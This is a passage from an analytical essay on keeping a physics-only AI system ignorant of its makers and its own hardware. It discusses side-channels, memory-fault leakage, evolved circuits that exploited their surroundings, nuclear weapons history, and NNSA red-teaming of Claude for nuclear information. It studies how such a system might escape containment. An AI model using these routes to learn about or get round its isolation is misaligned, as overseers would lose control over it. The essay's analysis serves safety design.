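| Fixed role for G | More than 10,000 | Yes |
| Both | 1.7 | Yes |

Energy conservation kept the simulation from diverging, and the fixed role for G let it follow the new law. Neither structure could produce the other's effect. The simulation was "stable" only in a weak sense, since even the best network's energy error was larger than the total starting energy.

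A network that conserved energy but had no fixed role for G did worse under reversed gravity when it was trained on more examples of ordinary gravity. Its error rose from 0.76 to 2.67 as the number of training examples increased from 32 to 512, because every new example showed bodies attracting each other. A network trained on both signs of G did learn to handle both, although its long simulations still diverged.

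The same four researchers then applied the approach to charged particles and to shallow water. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, give a general condition for when a network can answer a question about a changed law. Let z be the state of the system and θ the quantity to change, such as charge or gravity. The developer assumes that the rule of change has the form

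θ g(z) + h(z),

and the network learns g and h. If it learns them accurately, the formula also holds for values of θ that never occurred in training. Without some assumption of this kind, no amount of data is enough. Countless functions agree at every value of θ in the training set and disagree everywhere else, and the data can't favour one of them.

With this structure, networks of about 9,000 parameters responded correctly to a reversal of charge in all ten runs on each of two electromagnetic systems. Unstructured networks of the same size did so in two runs on one system and four on the other. None of the unstructured networks tested, which had up to 100 million parameters, gave reliable answers. The structured network also failed after a change in a quantity for which it had been given no formula, such as the exponent in the water's pressure law. Its error was about a billion times its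 usual level, while a control network that had the missing formula succeeded.

The networks learned a good deal within the form they were given. One model trained on a mixture of worlds estimated the rate of energy loss as 0.481, when the true value was 0.5, and as almost exactly zero where no energy was lost. But its makers had supplied the part of the answer that lay outside the data, and Wang and colleagues state that their work is "not unsupervised law discovery". A wrong assumption can also go unnoticed. In the gravity study, Wang and colleagues gave a network the formula above in a world where the force depends on G². The network fitted the training data well but then predicted a reversal that doesn't happen.

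### Two readings of the evidence

These results can look encouraging to someone who hopes to keep an AI ignorant by restricting it to physics. A network that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not apply the law of gravity to a new task. Foundation models with far more varied training do badly when the time between frames changes. Models like these have learned little about the world, even the part they trained on, and they seem very unlikely to infer who built them.

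This ignorance is an unreliable safeguard because it was easy to remove. Liu and colleagues got a network to represent the force accurately by changing how positions entered it, adding noise and shortening its memory, without training it on any data about forces. The original type of network may already have contained a rough version of the force. Structured networks trained only on attraction correctly predict motion under reversed gravity once a developer writes in a single line of general physics. Developers have good reason to make such changes, and so remove the safeguard, because a model that fails under new conditions is of little use to an engineer.

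The small size of the networks is another reason for caution. Most of these experiments used networks with between a few thousand and about a hundred million parameters, far fewer than the leading language models have. The failures of such small networks are weak evidence about a physics-only system much more capable than its makers.

None of these experiments tests whether a model has learned anything about people, hardware or its own location. The simulated worlds contain no people or computers, and an orbit is the same whatever machine calculates it. The experiments can show whether a network learned a law from simulated data, but not whether it could have learned something about its operators from other data.

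The network failed to use the ample evidence for Newton's law in the orbit data, so a better design could fix the problem. Ignorance is more robust when the data contains no evidence to use. If a dataset contains no evidence about the operators' language, no design can learn that language from it, just as the laws of physics alone can't reveal initial conditions. Real datasets are rarely that clean. The Well, for example, includes a map of the Earth's mountains, and each improvement in how networks learn from physical data also improves what they can learn from a map.

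A developer would therefore want to inspect the trained model, but the disagreement over orbits suggests that inspection may be unreliable. So far, researchers with full access to small networks have tested for one of the simplest laws in physics, and one test found almost no trace of it while another found a correlation of 0.91. Both the inductive bias probe and a linear readout also require the researcher to say in advance what to look for. That is easy for gravity, whose formula has been known for centuries, but much harder for local facts that may be in terabytes of data without anyone having noticed. Garrabrant's case for a ban on human models also depends on inspection.

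## What physical knowledge reveals about the machine a system runs on

A developer would want to keep facts about the system's own computer out of a physics-only system more than most other local facts. Hardware and software isolate an AI, and a system that understood both might find a way around them. Teaching it physics seems to make this more likely, since computers are physical objects and chip designers have to learn physics.

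The worry combines three pieces of knowledge from different sources. The first is general semiconductor physics, which a good enough physicist could work out without knowing how computers on Earth are built. Pure silicon conducts electricity poorly because few of its electrons have enough energy to cross the band gap. A trace of phosphorus adds spare electrons, and a trace of boron leaves vacancies that act like positive charges. Engineers make a transistor by arranging regions of both types so that the voltage on one electrode controls whether current flows between two others. A handful of transistors can compute "and" or "not".

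Knowing how a particular chip is built is a different matter, since its design depends on accidents of commercial history. It also requires knowing about small variations that no layout file records, because manufacturing never produces two exactly identical copies of a chip.

Finally, a system might know that it is running on that chip, which it couldn't learn from chip layouts alone. A system trained on the complete layouts of a thousand processors would still need about ten more bits of information to identify its own.

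Physics provides only the general theory of semiconductors, so a system would need data to learn the details of the machine it runs on. Developers can withhold that data, but the system is always in contact with its computer and might learn something about it directly.

### Why a correct computation reveals nothing about its hardware

In security engineering, a side-channel is any route, other than the intended inputs and outputs, by which information enters or leaves a computation. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher who writes as davidad, argues in *Side-channels* that they are inevitable only for information leaving the computer, although common advice treats them as inevitable in general. An outside observer can use any physical instrument, such as a microphone, an accurate clock or a magnetic sensor, to learn what a computer is computing, but a program inside it has no instruments.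 If the program is a pure mathematical function, it could be running in many places, and the calculation would be the same in all of them.

The argument can be written in terms of probability. Let x be everything the system receives, including its program and training data. Let h be the hardware and its surroundings, and let s be the complete state of the computation at some step. A deterministic computation always produces the same state from the same inputs, so if the machine makes no mistakes,

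s = F(x),

and h does not appear in the formula. The state is then equally likely on every machine that can run the program, and Bayes' rule gives

P(h | s, x) = P(h | x).

The system can't learn anything about its hardware that wasn't already in its inputs, however much physics it knows and however cleverly it examines its own workings. At most, it can conclude that its operators have a certain amount of computing power. davidad isn't sure of even that, because the operators might have found a shortcut for the calculation.

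The argument holds only if the inputs pass the alternate-universe test, from the same post, and nothing that varies between runs affects the computation. So davidad rules out access to clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and asks for error-correcting memory.

Meta's training of its Llama 3 models shows why clocks are on the list. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that training speed varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day, because midday heat affected the GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation. Knowing physics would not give a system a record of those speeds, but it would let the system learn much more from one. A mathematics-only system would find a regular cycle in the record, whereas a physics-only system might infer that it is running on a rotating planet heated by a star.

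davidad thinks that AI developers don't meet either condition by default, but that a developer who cared could make training deterministic with no noticeable loss of speed. Blockchains already run programs this way, because every computer in the network has to reach the same result.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a deterministic form of training that Meta's engineers have used on a small scale to find faulty servers. Two runs on the same data should produce identical models, so a server that produces a different one is suspect. To make training deterministic, the engineers had to turn off several optimisations, which casts some doubt on the claim that determinism has no drawbacks.

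At full scale, developers have an incentive to give up determinism. With 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes. If the whole system has to stop for a 10-minute restart each time, it trains for only 44 per cent of the time. They instead let the healthy machines continue while the broken ones recover, which raises the figure to 80 per cent. But the amount of data in each training step then depends on which machines are working, so the finished model depends very slightly on which machines failed and when, as well as on the training data.

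### Counting the faults

Readers of davidad's post objected that number formats carry hints about the machine, and that real hardware is imperfect. davidad answered that binary numbers are probably common to computers everywhere, since human manufacturers all moved to them from decimal designs, so they reveal little about who built a machine. For the imperfections, he offered a calculation. He quoted a range of 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and estimated that OpenAI's GPT-3 took 1 to 3 million device-hours to train. The expected number of faults is the rate multiplied by the time:

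lowest: 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 1 × 10⁶ = 0.0002

highest: 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06

Even the highest figure means one fault in about 17 such training runs, so a system inside the run would probably get zero bits from this source.

Training runs have grown far larger since GPT-3 in 2020. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that xAI used 246 million H100 GPU-hours to train its 2025 model, Grok 4. At the same rates, that would give between 0.05 and 5 faults. The largest runs today may well use more GPU-hours.

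Even this is probably too low, because a "device" in davidad's range may be a single memory chip rather than a whole GPU. He attributed the range to a US government study, and it closely matches the one in *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, 2015), which analysed the memory of two supercomputers at US national laboratories. For faults that a common form of error correction may miss, the paper reports rates of 0.2 to 21.7 per billion hours per device, depending on the manufacturer. A device in that study is a single memory chip, and each node of the supercomputer had 288. An H100 has about 40 memory chips, so if this was davidad's source, the totals should be about 40 times as high.

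Error rates depend heavily on the unit counted. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, counted whole memory modules, each holding many chips, and found about 1,081 errors per billion hours that the hardware detected but could not correct. This is about 50 times the top of davidad's range, although detected errors are less of a concern here because the machine registers that the data is wrong.

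Records of actual training runs provide a separate check. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) studies hardware errors that alter a calculation without triggering an alarm. It cites six such incidents in 54 days of training at Meta, and disruptions every one to two weeks in training Google's Gemini models. Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs, so its six incidents occurred over about 21 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run that used as many GPU-hours as Grok 4's would have about 70 incidents.

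| Basis of the estimate | GPT-3 (1 to 3 million hours) | Grok 4 (246 million hours) |
|---|---|---|
| davidad's rates, counting each GPU as one device | 0.0002 to 0.06 | 0.05 to 5 |
| The same rates, counting 40 memory chips per GPU | 0.008 to 2.4 | 2 to 200 |
| Silent errors noticed at Meta | 0.3 to 0.9 | About 70 |

These are rough estimates. The supercomputers used an older type of memory. Meta's six incidents include processor errors as well as memory errors, but exclude any that nobody noticed. Still, davidad's expectation of zero faults no longer holds for the largest training runs.

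He also argued that even if a few bits got in, they would be "about as random as they come", and no algorithm could turn them into knowledge of life on Earth. This argument holds up better than his first, because the chance of a bit flipping doesn't depend on, say, the language the operators speak.

Faults are not perfectly random, however, and can vary with altitude. Sridharan and colleagues compared a supercomputer at Los Alamos, more than 2,200 metres above sea level, with one near sea level in Oakland. One manufacturer's memory had almost three times as many temporary faults at Los Alamos, probably because more cosmic radiation reaches the ground there. Another manufacturer's memory had slightly fewer at Los Alamos than in Oakland. A complete list of a machine's faults would therefore give a weak clue to its altitude, but only to a reader who already knew which company made the memory.

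Defective machines leave stronger patterns. In one of Meta's runs on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by numerical errors to just seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters, out of two trillion in the model, suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Such a pattern could reveal a little about how the hardware groups its data. But Meta's engineers took between several hours and several days to find the cause of these errors, even though they had diagnostic tools and knew which server held which part of the model. A system that saw only its own parameters would have much less information.

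davidad recommends strong error correction mainly for a different reason. The worst fault he can imagine would flip the sign of a number that encodes a system's goals, much as a software bug once reversed the reward for GPT-2.

### Circuits shaped by real silicon

A system running a deterministic computation can know all of semiconductor physics and still learn almost nothing about its machine. By contrast, in two experiments at the University of Sussex, search methods that contained no physics found circuits that depended on the particular hardware and even on other equipment in the room.

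In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used a field-programmable gate array, a chip whose cells can be rewired by software. He wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The circuit could use only the 100 cells in a 10-by-10 corner of the chip. He provided no outside components and no clock, which would have made the task easy. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones vary, so it was not obvious how any arrangement of cells could measure the difference.

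A string of 1,800 bits described each possible circuit. Thompson's program started with 50 random strings, loaded each one onto the real chip and played it ten half-second tones. Apart from some calibration, the score was proportional to

| average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz |.

The program copied the best string into the next generation unchanged. It made the other 49 by combining higher-scoring strings and flipping two or three bits at random. Each test took about five seconds, and the whole experiment took two to three weeks.

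The best circuit in the first generation produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input to its output. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, apart from rare spikes that disappeared by about generation 4,100. Before then, the circuits produced waveforms that Thompson thought would look "utterly absurd to a digital designer". The chip's makers had designed its cells for logic, with every signal either on or off, but the search had used the transistors' behavior between those two states.

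To find out which cells mattered, Thompson fixed the outputs of as many as he could without affecting performance. That left 32 cells. Some of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he fixed them. Fixing one of these disrupted the circuit badly, even though no other part of the circuit used the result it computed. He suggested that such cells affected their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic fields.

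The circuit also depended on the piece of silicon where it had evolved. When Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip, its performance fell by about 7 per cent, and the circuit needed 100 more generations to recover fully. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range of the experiment, but made mistakes when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening.

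*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search that picked up signals from outside the circuit. Layzell had built a board on which software could connect ten transistors in almost any way. He wanted a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady signal at that frequency. Oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so the score also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

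Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They had become radio receivers, with the tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial, and were amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals happened to be steady for the two thousandths of a second in which the program took its measurements. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when someone's hand came near.

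Even real oscillators could depend on their surroundings. Some stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. In earlier experiments, Layzell found circuits that worked only while the oscilloscope was connected, because it had become part of them. Replacing the transistors with supposedly identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent, which no description of the design would have revealed.

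The programs that found these circuits needed only to try many configurations on real hardware and keep those with higher scores. They had no concept of radio waves or transistors. Thompson's final string could hold at most 1,800 bits of information, about twice as much as the constants of physics to ten digits each. That was enough to tie it to one patch of silicon and a range of temperatures. This suggests that a developer who wants to keep a system from learning about its hardware should worry more about feedback from the hardware than about teaching it physics.

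The comparison has limits. The circuits came to depend on their surroundings, but they had no model of those surroundings that could be used to answer a new question. Both experimenters also deliberately removed the constraints that make ordinary chips predictable. A neural network runs on a chip whose designers worked hard to keep stray fields and small temperature changes from affecting any result, and most training scores the network on its results, which are the same on every machine. Knowledge of physics would probably also make feedback more useful. Thompson's program needed about 200,000 tests because it had no model of what it was testing, and a system with knowledge of transistors might learn as much from far fewer.

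### When the task is to design chips

If developers ask a physics-only system to design chips, as with Byrnes's faster processor, the request itself has to describe their technology. Determinism doesn't keep this information from the system, because it is part of the system's input, x.

How much the system learns about its own machine depends on what it is asked to design. A washing machine controller might use an old manufacturing process and share little with an AI chip except general conventions. A request for a faster AI chip would probably include the current chip's design and examples of the neural networks the new one has to run. If those networks resembled the system itself in size and structure, it could reasonably guess that it was running on the current chip. The guess might be wrong, but the system would no longer have to consider every machine that physics allows. Customers want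 faster AI chips much more than better washing machine controllers, so a developer will be under pressure to accept the more revealing request.

Bird and Layzell argue that a search that tests its designs in simulation can't discover a sense its makers never thought of, because a programmer has to decide in advance what can affect what. A simulated circuit can't detect a soldering iron that isn't in the simulation. This is an advantage for a developer. The simulator may reveal a lot about how the makers build chips, but people put all of that information there, and others can review it. Nobody could list everything that might affect a measurement in a real laboratory.

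Working only in simulation is limiting because simulators leave things out. When Layzell simulated his evolved oscillators with all the stray capacitance he expected in the real circuit, they failed to oscillate. But this matters less in ordinary digital design than in most engineering. Thompson explains that designers restrict how the parts of a circuit can interact so that they can understand it without solving the equations for every piece of metal and silicon. These restrictions make real chips behave much like their simulations, so a system could do a good deal of chip design without any measurements from real hardware.

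Developers who want the last few per cent of performance will still be tempted to use measurements, as in the agents' tests on reprogrammable chips. If the test chip sits on a separate bench, the system learns about that chip and its surroundings. The risk is greater if developers ask the system to speed up its own training and score it by how fast its own machines run. The score then depends directly on the hardware the system runs on, as in Thompson's experiment, and the midday heat that slowed Meta's GPUs would also affect the score. Information also accumulates over repeated measurements. A verdict of "faster" or "slower" carries at most one bit, but 200,000 tests, about as many as Thompson's program needed, could carry 200,000 bits.

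Some of this risk applies to a mathematics-only system. Finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function is a problem in logic, and chip makers use theorem provers to check that processors do arithmetic correctly. A mathematics-only system asked to do such a check would receive a logical description of a real processor. It would understand less of the description, since it would know nothing about silicon or electricity, and the description would not include the chip's physical layout. But even without being taught any physics, it would have learned something about how its makers build their computers.

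## Nuclear weapons and energy as a historical test

Even if an AI system never learned anything about its makers, they could still do harm with what it taught them. Nuclear physics is the best-documented case of people turning physical knowledge into power over the world. In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, and in August 1945 the United States used that discovery to destroy two cities. Historians know in detail what the physicists had worked out at each stage and what other people had to supply, so this history is a good test of how much physical knowledge can do by itself.

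### From a Berlin laboratory to a workable plan

In the early 1930s, leading physicists did not expect to get useful energy from the atomic nucleus any time soon. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010) recounts that Ernest Rutherford, the first to turn one element into another, dismissed the hope as "moonshine" in 1933. Albert Einstein compared firing particles at atoms to shooting in the dark at scarce birds.

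Einstein had published E = mc² in 1905, so physicists could already calculate how much energy a given loss of mass would release. But the formula cannot be used to predict which nuclei will split, or whether one split will set off another. Physicists had to learn that from experiments on particular materials. Enrico Fermi split uranium in 1934 without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann recognised the fragments four years later, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated how much energy the process released. Each split also releases neutrons, uncharged particles that can split more atoms. If enough of them do, the splitting continues as a chain reaction.

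Niels Bohr told American physicists about fission in January 1939. By March 1940 they knew that the form of uranium that would split most readily in a reactor was a rare one, making up about one atom in 140. Fermi had guessed that it was the common form. In the same month Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might be small enough for an aircraft to carry. By July 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD had developed their work into specific plans and estimated that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Gosling credits the committee's report with turning around the American effort, whose first government money had been a grant of $6,000.

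By then physicists had told two governments that a bomb was possible, roughly how powerful it would be and what it would need to be made of. Only physicists could have told them this, so in that sense the physics was necessary. But they could not finish even the physics on paper. A bomb needs a much faster chain reaction than a reactor does. To measure whether the rare form of uranium would sustain such a reaction, they needed concentrated samples, which nobody had made yet.

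### Where the money went

Making those samples was hard because the two main forms of uranium are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1 per cent. According to Gosling, a single 1940 instrument would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. The United States solved the problem with enormous factories at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It also built reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, to make plutonium, an artificial element that can sustain a chain reaction. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists what the government had spent by the end of 1945.

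| Site or purpose | Work | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Mainly separating uranium | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | 390 | 21% |
| Special materials | Mostly raw uranium | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos | Designing the bombs | 74 | 4% |
| Other research and development | | 70 | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water | | 64 | 3% |

*The price of the Manhattan Project*, by the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013), estimates that about 80 per cent of the project's money went on plants for producing nuclear material. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where most popular accounts of the bomb take place, received 4 per cent. By 1945 about 75,000 people lived at Oak Ridge, one of the production sites, and 6,000 at Los Alamos, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*. At its peak the project employed nearly 130,000 people.

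Wellerstein thinks this explains why Germany never came close to a bomb. Its physicists were behind on some points and wrong on others, but their understanding was not far off. Germany lacked an industrial programme to put it to use. Japan had also built several cyclotrons (machines that speed up particles to bombard atoms), but could not give the work priority as shortages grew.

Britain is a better comparison than Germany, whose physics was weaker and whose government never settled on a coherent strategy. British scientists and refugees had done much of the best early theory, and in 1941 they were more confident than the Americans. But Britain could not afford a full programme while it was fighting for survival, so it sent its scientists to join the American one.

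Spending is a poor measure of importance, since a step that takes 4 per cent of the budget may still be essential. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no atomic bomb without scientists, but that "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb".

### Reactors and bombs

A nuclear chain reaction can produce heat for a power station if engineers keep it steady, or an explosion if nobody restrains it. The underlying physics is the same, and physicists studied both possibilities together in 1939.

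For a while, nuclear power and nuclear weapons seemed likely to develop separately. Fermi and Leo Szilard were planning a reactor at Columbia University that would use natural uranium. It might have powered ships, but it would have been far too big for a bomb. Then in early 1941 Glenn Seaborg identified plutonium at Berkeley, and by May he had shown that it splits even more readily than the rare form of uranium. Since a reactor could make plutonium from common uranium, Fermi and Szilard's power project had become a route to a weapon, though neither its design nor their intentions had changed.

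Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes nuclear technology as "inherently dual-use". A developer who wanted a physics-only system to help with reactors could leave out specialised weapons data, but would still have to include the chain reaction, which weapons also rely on. A ban on human models would not exclude it either, because the physics of fission contains nothing about how people think.

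### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s American officials spoke of the "Nth country" because they could not tell how many more states would acquire nuclear weapons. In the spring of 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California, which designs weapons for the US government, began an experiment to find out whether such a country could design a bomb with physics alone, without access to any secrets. Much of what outsiders know about the experiment comes from records published by the National Security Archive (2025), although government reviewers have blacked out most of the technical content.

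The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They were to design a weapon with a "militarily significant" yield that would improve a small nation's position in the world even if the nation built only a few. They could use the open literature, the laboratory's computers and unclassified technical help, but had to take care to avoid classified information.

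To prevent leaks, the managers kept the young physicists apart from the rest of the laboratory. A committee of experts communicated with them only in writing, because the physicists might have learned from a surprised expression that they were on the right track. Alice had a similar worry in the Arbital dialogue when she controlled the timing of her machine's answers, although she was trying to stop information from getting out of the machine, while Livermore was trying to stop it from reaching the physicists.

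Dobson and Selden finished their final draft in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They had decided early on that their imaginary country could afford only one kind of nuclear material, and they chose plutonium, partly because it was a more challenging and appealing problem. They admitted that they could have finished a uranium design much sooner. Two reviewers at the laboratory remarked that a real government might care more about quick results than about an appealing problem. The simplest design would therefore probably have taken less than three person-years.

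Nobody built the device, and its test in April 1967 was hypothetical. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing the CIA, the State Department and other agencies in the style of a television news programme. They did not learn that the device would have worked until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang". Its power would have been of the same order as the Hiroshima bomb's. The design was apparently detailed enough for a machine shop to make the parts, and the weapon would have fitted in an aeroplane or a truck, but not on a missile.

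The experiment is the closest historical equivalent to a test of a physics-only system. It suggests that open physics is enough to produce a credible design, at least for capable people. An AI trained on today's published physics would have far more to read than Dobson and Selden did, and there is no obvious reason it would need a model of people to do what they did.

The result depended partly on who the physicists were. Frank thought that not just any three physicists could have succeeded, because the laboratory selected its recruits strictly and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that a bomb was possible and had twenty years of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. They were confident in their fission design without a test, but saw no way to design a credible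 hydrogen bomb without one.

The experiment did not test whether the Nth country could build the weapon it had designed. An appendix to the report estimates the cost of doing so, and plutonium is again the main expense. A reactor and the processing plants would have cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run. Running them would have taken a staff of several hundred, whereas the design had needed two or three people at a time.

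### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even with money and factories, a country might still lack skills that no document contains. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi of the University of Edinburgh argued that the world could lose the ability to make the bomb, contrary to the common assumption that it cannot be uninvented. They reasoned that this ability depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people gain by practice and that written descriptions do not convey, such as how to ride a bicycle. If the people who have such skills die without training successors, a later generation would have to go through something like the original invention again.

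Their history supports them up to a point. Before Los Alamos opened, the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to work there because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists were among the best in Europe, had Stalin's full support, and set out to copy the design. They still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also tried to copy the bomb, with the help of scientists who had worked on it, and took even longer.

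It is hard to tell how much of these delays missing skills caused. The Soviet Union had to create a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, and that alone might have taken most of the four years. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the effort this took, and they accept that people prepared to take short cuts might build a crude device reasonably quickly. Their argument is strongest for reliable, sophisticated weapons. The designers they interviewed at Los Alamos and Livermore insisted that even the best computer simulations did not remove the need for human judgement, and the United States had only a few dozen fully experienced designers.

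Livermore's own early tests are a cleaner example, because the laboratory had enough money and material. Its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, yet their first two tests failed, and one did not knock over the tower that held the device. Michael Dennis describes these failures in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*. He adds that the new laboratory was deliberately trying unfamiliar materials and techniques, which would have made failure more likely for anybody.

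Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme fail more often in its early stages, cost more and take longer, but does not stop it. He also notes that tacit knowledge does not stay tacit forever. Biologists once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction, and now they buy a machine that does it.

Iran's early work on uranium enrichment shows how this can happen. Its engineers had the materials and plenty of information for building centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate its two forms. But many of the machines destroyed themselves, and the engineers probably lost weeks of work before they found the cause. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) reports that technicians had assembled the centrifuges with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that threw them off balance.

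Carrigan offers this as a case of tacit knowledge, but it takes one sentence to explain. She quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition, which covers knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". The part in brackets matters a great deal to an AI developer. A system trained on text and equations will not have a skill that cannot be put into words, and could not pass it on. But if people just never wrote the skill down, a system could learn it from a single laboratory notebook, or work it out by asking what might unbalance a fast rotor. Nobody knows how weapons skills divide between the two kinds.

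Carrigan also writes that states acquire such skills by educating their own scientists, sending some of them abroad to work in civil nuclear laboratories, and bringing them home. They rarely recruit foreign weapons experts. Five South African laboratory heads trained at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and at least one of them later ran the country's Atomic Energy Board. Practical skill therefore carries over from nuclear energy to weapons, much as theory does.

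R. Scott Kemp, a former science adviser to the US State Department, more directly challenges the idea that technical difficulty keeps countries from building nuclear weapons. His *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) cites evidence that even developing countries may already have the technical ability they need. The central example is the basic gas centrifuge, which dates from the 1960s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp's historical study found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "a minimum of technical and human resources". He argues that the technology has stood still while the abilities of states have grown.

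Kemp's evidence also complicates the lesson of the Manhattan Project's budget, because it shows that the cost of materials is a barrier that better knowledge can lower. The wartime scientists knew the principle of the centrifuge but estimated that they would need tens of thousands of machines, and the finished project used other methods in vast buildings. Later engineers learned to make better centrifuges, and uranium enrichment came within reach of much poorer countries. A physics-only system that was very good at engineering might reduce the cost of many industrial processes, and its makers could not assume that enrichment would be an exception.

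Still, every nuclear weapons programme has needed material, equipment and a staff. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, takes up MacKenzie and Spinardi's idea and treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills and institutions, which governments could take apart piece by piece. On this view, physics is the only piece that disarmament could not remove, because textbooks would survive, as MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept. If they are right, governments can tolerate widespread knowledge of nuclear physics as long as they control enough of the other pieces.

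### What governments kept secret

The US government reached a similar view in 1945, when it published the Smyth Report, an official account of the project. The report is mostly physics. Wellerstein explains that the physics was the easiest part to release, because physicists around the world already knew about chain reactions and the basic ideas behind reactors and enrichment. The authorities left out the chemistry, metallurgy and practical engineering of the plants, which had been much harder to work out.

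Congress then went much further with the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called Restricted Data. This includes information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and its use in generating energy. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is classified from the moment somebody conceives it, wherever that person works, until the Department of Energy releases it. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden therefore needed high-level security clearances even though they were not to read anything secret, because their own ideas would be classified.

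In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* tested the law by planning to print Howard Morland's article "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It". Its editor later said the working hypothesis had been that official secrecy was a sham and there were no real secrets left to protect. In remarks recorded by MPR (1979), he objected that the law covered nuclear energy as well as weapons, which made it hard for citizens to ask questions about either.

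The government asked a federal court to stop publication. Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on 9 March (*United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979) and later ruled for the government, although American courts hardly ever forbid a publication in advance. He could see no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate policy, and he feared that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" (First Amendment Encyclopedia, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*).

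*The Progressive* appealed, but the government dropped the case after other newspapers published the material. No higher court decided whether the government may stop people from publishing nuclear secrets they worked out themselves. In practice, if one outsider can reconstruct a piece of physics from public sources, others can too, so a court order against the first will not keep it secret for long.

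US export controls restrict ordinary science much less. They exempt fundamental research, meaning research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists normally publish and share, provided the researchers have not agreed to withhold them. The exemption does not override the Atomic Energy Act or cover equipment. For example, a physicist may publish a new theory of how nuclei split but needs a licence to export a centrifuge. Mathematicians have come closest to comparable restrictions in cryptography, where the United States once classed strong encryption software as a munition.

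A developer might try to copy this arrangement by training a physics-only system solely on what scientists may freely publish. That rule would be simple to state and would keep out the most sensitive engineering data, but the system might still work out secret information. Dobson and Selden worked under almost exactly that rule, reading only public material, and their work was secret enough that most of it is still blacked out.

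### A filter for nuclear conversations

General-purpose AI models are trained on much of published physics, so their developers already face the problem. Anthropic has tried to solve it by monitoring what people ask, in partnership with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. Starting in April 2024, the agency's experts tried to get dangerous information out of Anthropic's Claude models in a top secret computing environment. Anthropic believed that no leading AI model had been used in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

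After a year of this, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a level of secrecy that let the company's staff see it and use it to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless ones. Because the agency could not share its secrets and the company did not want to share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

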